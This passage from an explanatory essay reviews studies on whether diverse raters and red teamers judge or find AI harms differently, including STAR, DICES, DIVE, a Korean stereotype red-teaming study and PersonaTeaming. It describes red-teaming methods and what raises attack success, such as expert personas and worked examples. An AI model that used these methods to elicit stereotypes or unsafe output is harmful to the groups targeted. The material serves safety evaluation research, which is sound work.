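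Fazelpour and Steel also gave agents a preference for choosing what others in their own group chose, even against their private beliefs. A single out-group member weakened this pressure to conform and improved the team's choices, provided the preference was slight. When it was stronger, the two groups tended to settle on different options, and mixed teams did worse than uniform ones. Fazelpour and Steel caution managers against treating these results as a reason to stir up distrust between employees.

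This argument can apply only to reviewers who interact and know, or guess, something about one another's backgrounds, so it doesn't apply to crowdworkers who label outputs separately at home. A panel that argues over a joint report might benefit from diversity, but Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that diverse groups are more likely to do well when power is fairly equal and leaders value members' contributions. The Chinese government project described earlier, in which six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, seems unlikely to show this benefit.

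### A say for the people affected

The make-up of a review team could matter even if diverse teams noticed no more harms than uniform ones, because some decisions require judging whether a trade-off is fair. In the earlier example, the developer could equalise the error rates for groups A and B by making the model slightly better for B and worse for A. A statistician can calculate the size of each change but can't decide on technical grounds whether the exchange is fair. The people affected by the errors have a claim to take part in that decision.

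Fazelpour and De-Arteaga connect each kind of diverse team to a political ideal. Egalitarian teams reflect equal participation, representative teams reflect representative democracy, and normic teams reflect social justice. When officials consider software that predicts reoffending, for example, Black, Latinx and Indigenous communities might be owed more places on the team than their population share because the US criminal justice system has disproportionately harmed them. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga also object to valuing diversity only for its effect on performance, because people from marginalised groups then have to justify their presence by producing benefits.

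However, reviewers chosen by a company may represent only themselves. Their communities did not elect them and can't replace them, and many members may disagree with them. Consultation can also make a bad system look respectable. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that including a distrustful community may increase its trust in an algorithm, which is good only if the algorithm is trustworthy.

These are reasons to give affected people more control, for instance by letting them choose their own representatives and requiring the developer to answer their objections, rather than to leave them out. The argument applies to AI review only if participants have real influence over whether and how the system is used. A person who is paid by the hour to rate 200 answers, and whom a majority vote can always override, has very little influence. Patients who could reject Emma before their surgery bought it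 would have much more, although their approval would not improve its ability to understand a Yorkshire accent.

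## Rating studies: do different people judge the same output differently?

People from different groups judge the same outputs differently on average, which is the first assumption in the case for diverse review teams. But the differences between groups are usually small, and people within a group also disagree a great deal.

### Separating groups from individuals

Researchers measure these differences by asking many people whose backgrounds are known to score the same outputs. If each group scored different outputs, one group could look stricter only because it saw worse ones.

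Comparing the groups' averages can still mislead. Suppose 25 women and 25 men each score 350 chatbot answers for harm, from 0 to 4. The 17,500 scores come from only 50 people, some of whom score harshly on every answer. If people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between women and men is at least ±0.28 points, however many answers each person scores. An analyst who treated the scores as 17,500 independent opinions would calculate a much smaller margin, and might conclude that women and men judge harm differently when the sample just happened to include a few harsh women.

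A multilevel model deals with this by splitting each score into parts:

score = overall average + effect of this answer + group's tendency + person's own tendency + noise

The model estimates all the parts together. It assumes that people's own tendencies cluster around their group's, so it moves each person's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the person has scored few answers. Xu and Jurgens (2026) call this partial pooling in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement between raters. Suppose the noise has four times the variance of people's own tendencies. Someone who scores four answers one point higher than their group does gets an estimated tendency of half a point. With 36 such answers, the estimate rises to 0.9 points.

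Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. When two people from different groups disagree about an answer, the cause may therefore be this inconsistency rather than a difference between the groups.

### Provoking a chatbot

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. That total counts every answer separately, and raters answered up to 24 questions per conversation. Counting each rater once per conversation gives about 115,000 ratings.

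Raters in India and the United States judged 990 of the conversations. Another 123 Americans each judged all of the other 350. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 21 to 25 raters in each of the Asian, Black, Latino and white groups, and 13 multiracial raters. These quality checks are sensible, but they could also exclude someone who sincerely found nothing wrong.

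A judgment counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or company policy. By this rule, 33% of judgments were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and the rest were unsure. Among ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed with each other most when measured by reliability score, but white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer.

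Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits matter more than others. They explored multilevel models, but say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and badly designed questions. So the dataset is stronger evidence that people disagree about safety than that demographic differences explain the disagreement.

### Comments about African American and LGBTQ people

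*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had sampled a third of the comments for mentions of African American people and another third for mentions of LGBTQ people.

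The table compares each pool's odds of applying a label with the control pool's. Every difference is statistically significant except the African American pool's for toxicity.

| Label | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +4% | +1% |
| Attack on someone's identity | +10% | +6% |
| Insult | +8% | −6% |
| Profanity | +4% | +5% |
| Threat | +22% | +40% |

Most of these differences are small. If the control pool labeled 10% of comments as identity attacks, the LGBTQ pool would label about 11% that way. The 40% difference for threats could also be small in absolute terms. If the control pool saw a threat in 1% of comments, the African American pool would see one in about 1.4%. The true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones because Goyal and colleagues used an ordinary regression, which did not estimate each rater's own tendency as a multilevel model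 would.

Small average differences can hide larger disagreements about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out across all comments. With only five raters per pool, two pools of similar people would also sometimes differ by a full point, so chance explains some of the 12%.

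The comments with the most disagreement suggest that raters' knowledge and experience also affect their judgments. One commenter remarked sarcastically that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter predicted that people would call a white gunman "mentally ill" instead of a terrorist. All five control raters called that toxic, and none of the African American raters did. A filter trained only on the control pool's ratings could therefore miss one kind of attack on Black people and also delete complaints about racism. But the researchers picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so they are far from typical.

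The selection of raters may have reduced the differences. Raters had to agree with the researchers' answers on at least 75% of the screening questions, and the recruiting company chose the highest scorers. The questions contained no ambiguous cases about either group, but the screening could still have excluded people with an unusual idea of toxicity.

### Generated images

For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues recruited 637 people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, first for how harmful they found the image and then for how harmful they thought others would find it. The resulting dataset, DIVE, has about 32,000 responses to 1,000 images and the prompts that produced them.

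The table shows how often a rater from the first group would give a higher score than a rater from the second, with ties split equally. If the groups did not differ, the figure would be 50%.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters compared with white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18 to 27 compared with 44 and over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

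All these differences are statistically significant, but the one for age is too small to matter in practice. Even with the largest difference, the white rater would give the higher score 43% of the time. Differences may be smaller on ordinary images, because Rastogi and colleagues took their images from a public contest to make image generators produce unsafe pictures, and favoured those that people had already disagreed about.

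Combining traits revealed more than looking at each one alone. The researchers divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with outsiders, so a ratio above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.12 for Black raters overall, but about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.3 for those aged 28 to 43. After a correction for testing many groups, no other single trait or pair had a ratio significantly above 1. A team that balances ethnicity and age separately could still have no young Black members.

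Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small panels that companies typically use. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and counted the images that only the first panel would usually flag. Of the 450 images about bias, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other panel would pass, a substantial number of potential faults for a developer to check. Because each of these panels came entirely from one group, adding one member of that group to a mixed panel would probably have a smaller effect.

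Wang, Díaz and colleagues, in *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), analysed what are apparently the same ratings, along with 5,372 comments that the 637 raters had written about them. These are the average scores from 0 to 4:

| Raters | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
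| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, but this gap was smaller for women than for men, and larger for white raters than for non-white raters. Wang and colleagues thought women and non-white raters might be reacting to pictures of people like themselves. When they removed the 350 sexual or gender-related images, the difference between women's and men's gaps barely changed, from 0.155 to 0.140 points. When they removed the 200 images about race or nationality, the difference between white and non-white raters' gaps went from 0.071 to 0.074 points.

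So images of the raters' own groups did not account for these differences. If the same is true of harm scores in general, demographic matching is too narrow a policy, because a woman's rating of a violent image may differ from a man's as much as her rating of a sexist one. But the test is not conclusive, because it measured the gap between the two scores instead of the harm scores themselves, and some of the remaining images probably still showed women. Raters in Goyal's study disagreed more often about comments that mentioned one of the two groups. The red-teaming project STAR, discussed later, used matched raters.

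The comments show that a harm score can measure several things at once. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, often because a face was distorted or red paint looked like blood. Some judged the prompt instead of the picture. Others seemed to focus more on nudity than on a stereotype in the same image. A third of the raters left no comments and 14% left more than 20 each, so these explanations come disproportionately from a minority of raters.

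People may also use the scale differently. If one rater gives three images 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the second may see more harm or may just prefer higher numbers. A developer who rejects everything rated 3 or above will reject one image based on the first rater's scores and two based on the second's. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose checking whether trained raters, or the rest of the crowd, are more likely to consider an image unsafe when a group scores it higher. A multilevel model can correct for someone who always scores a point high, but it is harder to correct for someone who uses only the two ends of the scale.

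### The ecological fallacy

Inferring an individual's view from their group's average is an ecological fallacy. Women in the image study rated harm to themselves 0.21 points higher than men did, on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is plausible on this scale, a rater's sex accounts for less than 1% of the variation. A developer who hires one woman to find out what women think could easily get an answer that most women would reject. Fifty women would give a much better estimate, but few review teams have that many members from each group.

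Orlikowski and colleagues made this argument in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), after testing whether demographic traits help predict individuals' ratings of toxic comments. According to Zhang and Çöltekin's *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), the earlier team grouped raters by one trait at a time and added a separate layer to the model for each subgroup. The predictions were no better than those of a model without traits or one that assigned people to groups at random.

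Zhang and Çöltekin reached a different conclusion in April 2026 using the same toxicity data and a second dataset of hate speech. They gave their model each rater's whole combination of traits, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. The model also learned to place people who gave similar ratings closer together. The table compares its predictions of individual ratings with those of a model that used only the text and learned from majority votes. A perfect score is 1. The researchers repeated the comparison with three different encoders, the parts of a model that turn a comment into numbers.

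| Task | Encoder | Text only | Text and traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 |
| Hate speech | RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 |
| Toxicity | Sentence-BERT | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| Toxicity | BERT | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| Toxicity | RoBERTa | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The researchers emphasise the results with Sentence-BERT, where traits appear to help a great deal, but the text-only model did unusually badly with that encoder. With the other two encoders, the gain from traits was about 0.01 for hate speech, which is within the variation between training runs, and 0.03 to 0.04 for toxicity.

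Some of that gain may come from the model recognising individual raters. Almost everyone whose ratings were in the hate speech test had also rated other comments in the training data, as had at least 1,765 of the 2,656 people in the toxicity test. A detailed combination of traits may fit only a few raters, so the model could learn that a particular person is strict without learning anything about the groups that person belongs to.

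Zhang and Çöltekin also tried to rank the traits. People whom the model placed close together had the same level of education 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as chance would predict, and the same gender about 1.7 times as often. These ratios are hard to compare because two random people share a gender about half the time, so that ratio can't exceed about 2. Education has more categories, so its limit is higher.

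Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tried to explain why such studies conflict. They randomly split one hate speech dataset into training and test sets 1,400 times and measured how much adding demographic traits improved each model. Traits tended to help more when the training set was larger, and when raters mostly agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. A group's habits are easier to learn when raters agree, and they are more useful for predicting ratings of disputed comments, where the text alone isn't enough.

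The researchers then built a model that first predicts a rating from the text and uses the rater's traits mainly when that prediction is uncertain. They scored its predictions on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In the hate speech data, where none of the test raters appeared in the training data, using traits raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points. In a second dataset, it raised the score by 2 to 4 points, but the same people had rated the training and test comments, and the dataset's makers had deliberately included disputed comments. Using traits could also make predictions worse for comments that everyone agreed about.

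Still, people's traits did help somewhat in predicting their ratings. Cai and Zafarani took pairs of people who had disagreed about the same comment and asked the model which one had called it hateful or offensive. The model answered more accurately when given their real traits than when given shuffled ones.

These results are compatible with the differences between Goyal's pools. The average rating from a group of hundreds can be measurably different even when members' traits barely help predict any one member's rating. Recruiting from more groups is therefore a reasonable way to change the average rating of a large pool, but it is unreliable for choosing a reviewer for a small team.

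### Language models in place of raters

Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so some developers ask a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this in September with 23 models that anyone can download. The study compared the models' ratings of intimacy in tweets, offensiveness in online comments and politeness in work emails with 43,402 ratings from 971 people.

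The researchers compared the whole spread of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive an angry comment on abortion laws was. Each man chose one of two points near the middle of the scale. Two women chose the lowest point, one chose the middle and one chose the highest. Both groups had the same average.

When the models were not told to represent anyone, their answers came closest to those of white and college-educated people. Telling them to answer as a member of a particular group helped 10 of the 11 base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned. Of the 12 models fine-tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are, it helped five, made no difference to two and made five worse.

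Assigning the models an identity increased error most in the cases where developers might most want to use the method. When these 12 models rated offensiveness as a Black person, their answers moved further from Black people's real ratings. The added error was equivalent to shifting 30% of the ratings one more step along the five-point scale, and it was even larger for Black women.

The simulated differences between groups were larger than the real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.05 above the overall average, but telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.04. A developer who relied on these simulated raters could conclude that women are more easily offended, although the women in the study were not.

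Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but responded no better to demographic instructions. The largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the strongest current systems could behave differently. Results from other studies are mixed. Rastogi and colleagues found that telling a small model about a rater's demographics raised the correlation between its ratings and people's from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. When Cai and Zafarani added traits to the prompts of three models without further training, in five of six comparisons the models became worse at ranking hateful or offensive comments above harmless ones. Simulated raters may help find outputs that deserve a closer look, but this evidence doesn't support replacing people from the groups concerned with them.

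### Which judgment is right

When two groups of raters disagree, a developer has to choose which one to follow, because more ratings would only measure the disagreement more precisely. Aroyo and colleagues also had safety experts label the 350 conversations that every American rater judged. The experts disagreed with the majority of the diverse crowd on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A company that wants to enforce its safety policy could treat the 30% as the crowd's mistakes, while one that wants answers its users find acceptable could decide that its policy is too strict.

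In the image study, trained raters appeared too lenient instead, passing many images about bias that the diverse raters considered harmful. The choice of images probably exaggerated this, because Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to those with three "unsafe" votes out of six, always including one from the person who had submitted the image. At most two of the five trained raters had objected to those images, so the sample favoured images that most of them had passed.

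Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness research in this field describes how groups differ without saying how a model should treat them. That choice depends partly on values. Following the most offended group's ratings protects its members from insults, but could also mean removing sarcastic complaints about racism, as following the control raters' judgments would have done.

Disagreement between raters also doesn't show that a model trained on their ratings will change. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training a toxicity filter on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a public test of hate speech detection, the filter trained on LGBTQ raters' judgments scored 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's and 0.71 for the African American pool's. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The order reversed on a test set from the same collection of news comments, where the LGBTQ pool's filter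 scored 0.87, the control pool's 0.90 and the African American pool's 0.91. Different raters produced different filters, but which filter scored best depended on whose labels were in the test.

A filter sorts existing text, so testing one can't show whether ratings change what a chatbot writes. To test that, researchers have to fine-tune copies of the same model on different people's ratings and compare their answers. A 2025 study with American and German raters, discussed later, did this.

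## Red-teaming and audit studies: do different people find different harms?

There is much less evidence on whether people from different groups find different harms than on whether they judge harms differently. A rater scores an existing output, while a red teamer has to decide what to ask and what to try next after reading each answer. A Dalit red teamer could be better than others at recognising a caste insult without being any better at getting a chatbot to produce one.

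### STAR, an exercise with matched attackers

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, averaging 16 turns each, and tried to make it break a rule in its safety policy. A pool of 286 people rated the conversations. Most red teamers were also raters, but nobody worked on the same conversation twice. All 313 participants lived in the United States, and the attacks were in English.

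Software assembled each red teamer's instructions from up to five parts: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the red teamer chose and, for hate speech and stereotyping, a group to target. The target was an ethnic group, a gender or a combination, such as Black women. Members of the targeted group made half the attacks on it, and outsiders made the rest.

Two raters then judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not". The raters normally belonged to the targeted group, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference between the two groups.

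| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw a violation, both rules | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Raters who saw a violation, hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Raters who saw a violation, stereotyping | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

The published figures for out-group raters are inconsistent. A second table gives 38% for both rules together, while the text gives 30%, which would more than double the difference. The tables are more believable because they roughly fit the rates for the separate rules, but the combined rate of 39% is lower than both of those rates, which should not be possible.

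The evidence for a difference between raters is also weaker than the p-value suggests. Only 17% of these conversations were rated by both in-group and out-group raters, so the two groups mostly judged different conversations. The test also compared simple proportions, without accounting for some raters being stricter than others. And in-group raters were told that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which may have encouraged them to look harder.

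The attackers' results are inconclusive. A six-point difference with a p-value of 0.10 implies a margin of error of about 7 points, so in-group attackers could have been anywhere from one point worse to 13 points better at breaking any rule. On the assigned rule, the plausible range is from about 9 points worse to 3 points better, which is evidence against a large in-group advantage on that rule, though a modest one remains possible.

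Success rates also don't show what each attack exposed. Twenty successful attacks that all produce the same joke about women drivers expose only one harm. Weidinger and colleagues did not count how many different harms each group of attackers found. They also told everyone which group to target and which rule to break, which made the comparison fairer but removed a choice that people's backgrounds might strongly influence. A red teamer who has faced caste prejudice might think of testing for it when nobody else on the team would, and STAR's design could not detect that.

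The raters' written explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to accept a refusal or disclaimer as enough. These are impressions from a sample of explanations, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as measured differences.

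### Settling disagreements by arbitration

When two raters' scores differed by at least two points on the four-point scale, a third person read the conversation and both raters' explanations, then gave and explained their own rating. For attacks on a group, the third person also came from that group. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Unlike a majority vote, an arbitrator can consider the raters' reasons and be persuaded by a point that only one of them noticed, such as a slur that the other did not recognise. Most arbitrators partly agreed with both raters and explained what the two disagreed about, such as whether a chatbot "promotes" a stereotype by putting it in a story about someone who overcomes prejudice.

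Some disagreements had little to do with identity. Raters interpreted the instructions differently, and some blamed the attacker for tricking the chatbot. Clearer rules might settle those cases with less effort than a third rater would. Weidinger and colleagues did not compare arbitration with a majority vote on the same conversations, so the benefit of arbitration is plausible but unmeasured.

### What in-group red teamers bring

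In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people test a chatbot for stereotypes about themselves. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. These universities have a derogatory name, *jibangdae*, and employers, colleagues and even prospective partners may assume that their graduates are less able. Each participant had 45 minutes to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful statements about this group.

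Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many based their attacks on memories. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a wealthy area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so they invented a parent gossiping about a tutor. Others used job interviews, family meals and blind dates. Participants also used their discomfort as a guide, pressing further when an answer brought back the feeling of a past insult.

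These scenes are good evidence that experience gives red teamers material. One participant argued that people who had not faced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions", but no outsiders took part, so the study can't show whether this is true. A Seoul graduate with a younger brother at a regional university might have thought of the same family meal. The researchers had also supplied six general attack strategies, which most participants kept open while they worked, and attacks improved markedly after a first success. Some of the participants' skill therefore came from instruction and practice. Kim and colleagues call for research comparing in-group and out-group testers.

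The success rate is hard to compare with STAR's because participants judged their own attacks and used a broad definition of harm. Of 139 harmful behaviours they recorded, 27 were cases where the chatbot described real inequality as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants often considered a chatbot complicit when it failed to rebut a prejudiced remark. In STAR, out-group raters seemed more likely to make that objection. Targets of one stereotype may therefore notice a harm that targets of another overlook, which is a reason not to expect a single "in-group" view of harm.

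### What the work costs them

Participants' distress and negative emotions rose over the session, with effect sizes of about 1 (researchers usually call 0.8 large). They also became more conscious of being stereotyped. Their regard for their own group fell moderately, but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. One participant said of the chatbot's answers that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the model had learned from so many people's writing.

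Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included shame, a pounding heart and accepting the chatbot's insults without contesting them. A successful attack could be more distressing than a failed one because the participant then read a convincing insult, whereas some found a refusal comforting. But the one participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly presented regional graduates as inferior to provoke an answer.

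Most participants nevertheless described the experience positively. Fourteen wanted more time. Some were proud of their skill or felt that they were protecting others, and many said they would trust AI less readily in future. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much of the distress came from being the target of the abuse and how much anyone would feel after reading it for 45 minutes. The researchers also didn't follow up with participants. They had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so the harm could be greater for a less carefully screened team.

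The researchers let people stop at any time with full pay, had staff trained in counselling psychology watch for distress, and offered a breathing exercise afterwards. They did not test which of these precautions helped. They also suggest rewarding red teamers for documenting good answers, so that they don't always have to elicit an insult to succeed. This might help developers too, because participants complained that the chatbots expressed prejudice in many ways but objected to it in only a few, repetitive ones.

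Demographic matching can concentrate this burden on very few people. Six of STAR's participants, about 2%, identified as non-binary. If only non-binary raters may judge attacks on non-binary people, those six must read them all. Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as planned, so they collected fewer conversations about those groups. A developer that insists on matching must therefore recruit more people from small groups, run fewer tests on attacks against those groups, or give their members more abuse to read.

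### How much depends on the instructions

A uniform team with good instructions might find harms that a diverse team with poor instructions would miss. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warn that if the prompts in a red-teaming dataset do not reflect the experiences of LGBTQ+ people, young people or migrants, harms to them may go unexamined. A developer could recruit members of those groups or tell its existing team to test for harms to them.

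STAR shows how much instructions can influence what red-teamers look for. Weidinger and colleagues used software to sort conversations from several sources into 20 clusters by subject. The three clusters about sexism, racism and hatred of particular groups contained about 51% of STAR's conversations, compared with 15% of those from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise and 7% of those from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. Anthropic and DEF CON gave freer instructions, and many of their attackers focused on crime, passwords or private data instead. The exercises also used different people, models and incentives, so the difference can't be attributed to instructions alone.

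Because software had assigned target groups at random, the researchers could also compare how often the chatbot failed for each combination of ethnicity and gender. It was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men, although neither ethnicity nor gender alone made a significant difference. Even a diverse team, if free to choose its own targets, could easily have collected too few attacks on some combinations to detect this.

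Feffer, Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026). They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then took five sets of instructions written for human red teamers, including those from Anthropic's exercise and the Korean study. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions. An attacking model followed each version 100 times against each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the answers.

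Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%). Naming the harm more precisely reduced success for autonomy and physical harm, but the most precise instructions worked best for psychological harm. These results come from only five original texts, so the instructions with examples may have worked better for a reason other than the examples.

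They also estimated that attack success varied nearly as much with the kind of harm as with the model under attack. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. If 17% of attacks normally succeed, these changes would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%.

In STAR, in-group attackers' odds of breaking any rule were about 1.29 times those of out-group attackers, but that difference could be due to chance, and in-group attackers had lower odds of breaking the rule they were assigned. The two experiments do not show whether team composition or instructions matter more, because Feffer and colleagues used AI attackers and never varied who was attacking. Human attackers might ignore an example that an AI model would copy, or recognise a harm that their instructions did not mention.

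Past exercises don't help much to separate the effect of who is on a team from the effect of its working conditions, because different teams usually worked under different conditions. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of red-teaming practice, reports that subject experts tended to have more open-ended tasks and fewer limits on time or computing than crowdworkers. If the experts found subtler faults, the extra time could be the reason.

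Instructions are much easier to change than a team, but somebody still has to know what to include. The stroke survivor who needed Emma's speakerphone could have supplied that knowledge without testing the system herself.

### Faults that users and crowds bring to light

Users sometimes discover a bias without being asked to look. In September 2020 a doctoral student, Colin Madland, noticed that Twitter's automatic preview of a photograph of himself and a Black colleague kept showing his own, lighter face, whichever order the faces were in. Other users then posted long images with a light-skinned politician at one end and a dark-skinned one at the other, and swapped their positions to rule out a preference for the top or bottom. Twitter later removed the cropping software.

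For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) collected 17,984 tweets about this and three other cases. The other three were a credit card that often gave husbands higher limits than their wives, an app that redrew people of other ethnicities as white, and an art project designed to expose offensive labels in an image classifier. Some users proposed explanations, while others collected evidence, supplied context, expressed anger or spread the news. The researchers conclude that short, angry tweets and retweets seemed especially important for getting a response, though they added little evidence.

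These cases show that outsiders can find faults a company missed or left in place. They are weaker evidence about diversity, because thousands of users far outnumber an internal team and use the product in situations that a test may not include. Madland did not belong to the group the software cropped out, but he had a photograph that revealed the problem. Li and colleagues also chose prominent cases, which leaves out complaints that nobody noticed and suspicions that turned out to be wrong.

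Companies have tried to organise this kind of testing. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies. The practitioners said they involved users partly to overcome their own teams' blind spots. They had trouble recruiting people with relevant experience, and guiding users risked steering them back towards what the team already expected. Some also found that combining users' reports by majority vote could hide the bias they were looking for.

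A crowd can help decide which faults deserve attention, but it may overlook those affecting small groups. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (November 2026) used language models to generate everyday choices and to simulate people of different races, genders and political views making them. After filtering, they had 506 cases in which the simulated groups chose differently. They then showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from 306 of these cases and asked which of the two more urgently needed review, collecting 8,010 responses. The participants prioritized faults that the researchers had already found.

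Two participants who saw the same pair chose the same case only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Combining all the choices still placed 36 cases clearly above average and 34 clearly below. Participants gave more weight to higher-stakes decisions and to cases in which every simulated member of a group did the same thing. The size of the difference between groups mattered only for political views.

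Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. In one, all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones. The crowd ranked this case 276th of 306, and some participants found the characters' behaviour believable. In another case, simulated women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant complained that this made women look fearful, while another said it was what a woman would do.

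Reviewers can therefore miss a stereotype because it is familiar. Alexander and colleagues recommend preserving dissenting views and deliberately including affected communities. They did not compare the priorities of, say, non-binary participants with everyone else's, so their results support the first recommendation more directly than the second. Members of a group may also find stereotypes about themselves plausible, as some of the Korean red teamers did after reading the chatbot's answers.

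### Simulated red teamers

Developers increasingly use language models to generate attacks, and they can tell a model to write as a particular kind of person. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added such personas to an existing automated method. Two were experts with a motive to mislead (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were everyday users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs, a model invented new personas to suit each prompt. An expanded *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on six target models.

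| Persona | Success, one model (2025) | Success, six models (2026) | Variety of wording (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented everyday users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

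The experts raised the success rate in both versions. The two fixed everyday users did slightly better than no persona in the first version, but slightly worse across six models. Inventing everyday users produced the most varied wording but hardly changed the success rate. The researchers suggest that motives and skills make attacks succeed, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. That is only a reasonable guess, because there were just four handwritten personas and they differed in many ways at once.

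The variety score measures how few words the prompts share. A mother persona and a yoga instructor persona could ask for the same harmful stereotype in different words and score well, so a high score doesn't show that the personas found more kinds of harm. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded.

The 2026 paper warns that personas are far from capturing people's actual experience and can be stereotypical. This is a serious concern, given the earlier finding that simulated raters exaggerate differences between groups. A model playing a Dalit user might repeat what other people have written about Dalits, and so miss the insults that only Dalits tend to recognise.

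Personas may be more useful as prompts for human red teamers. In a trial with 11 professionals, all said the software's suggestions surprised them, even though they had written the personas themselves. People who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to pursue harmful content than those who invented a character. Writing as a character might give in-group testers some distance and make the work less painful, but the trial did not test this. Every participant worked by hand first and with personas last, so practice may explain some of the benefit.

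### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared mixed and uniform red teams of equal size and counted the different harms they found.

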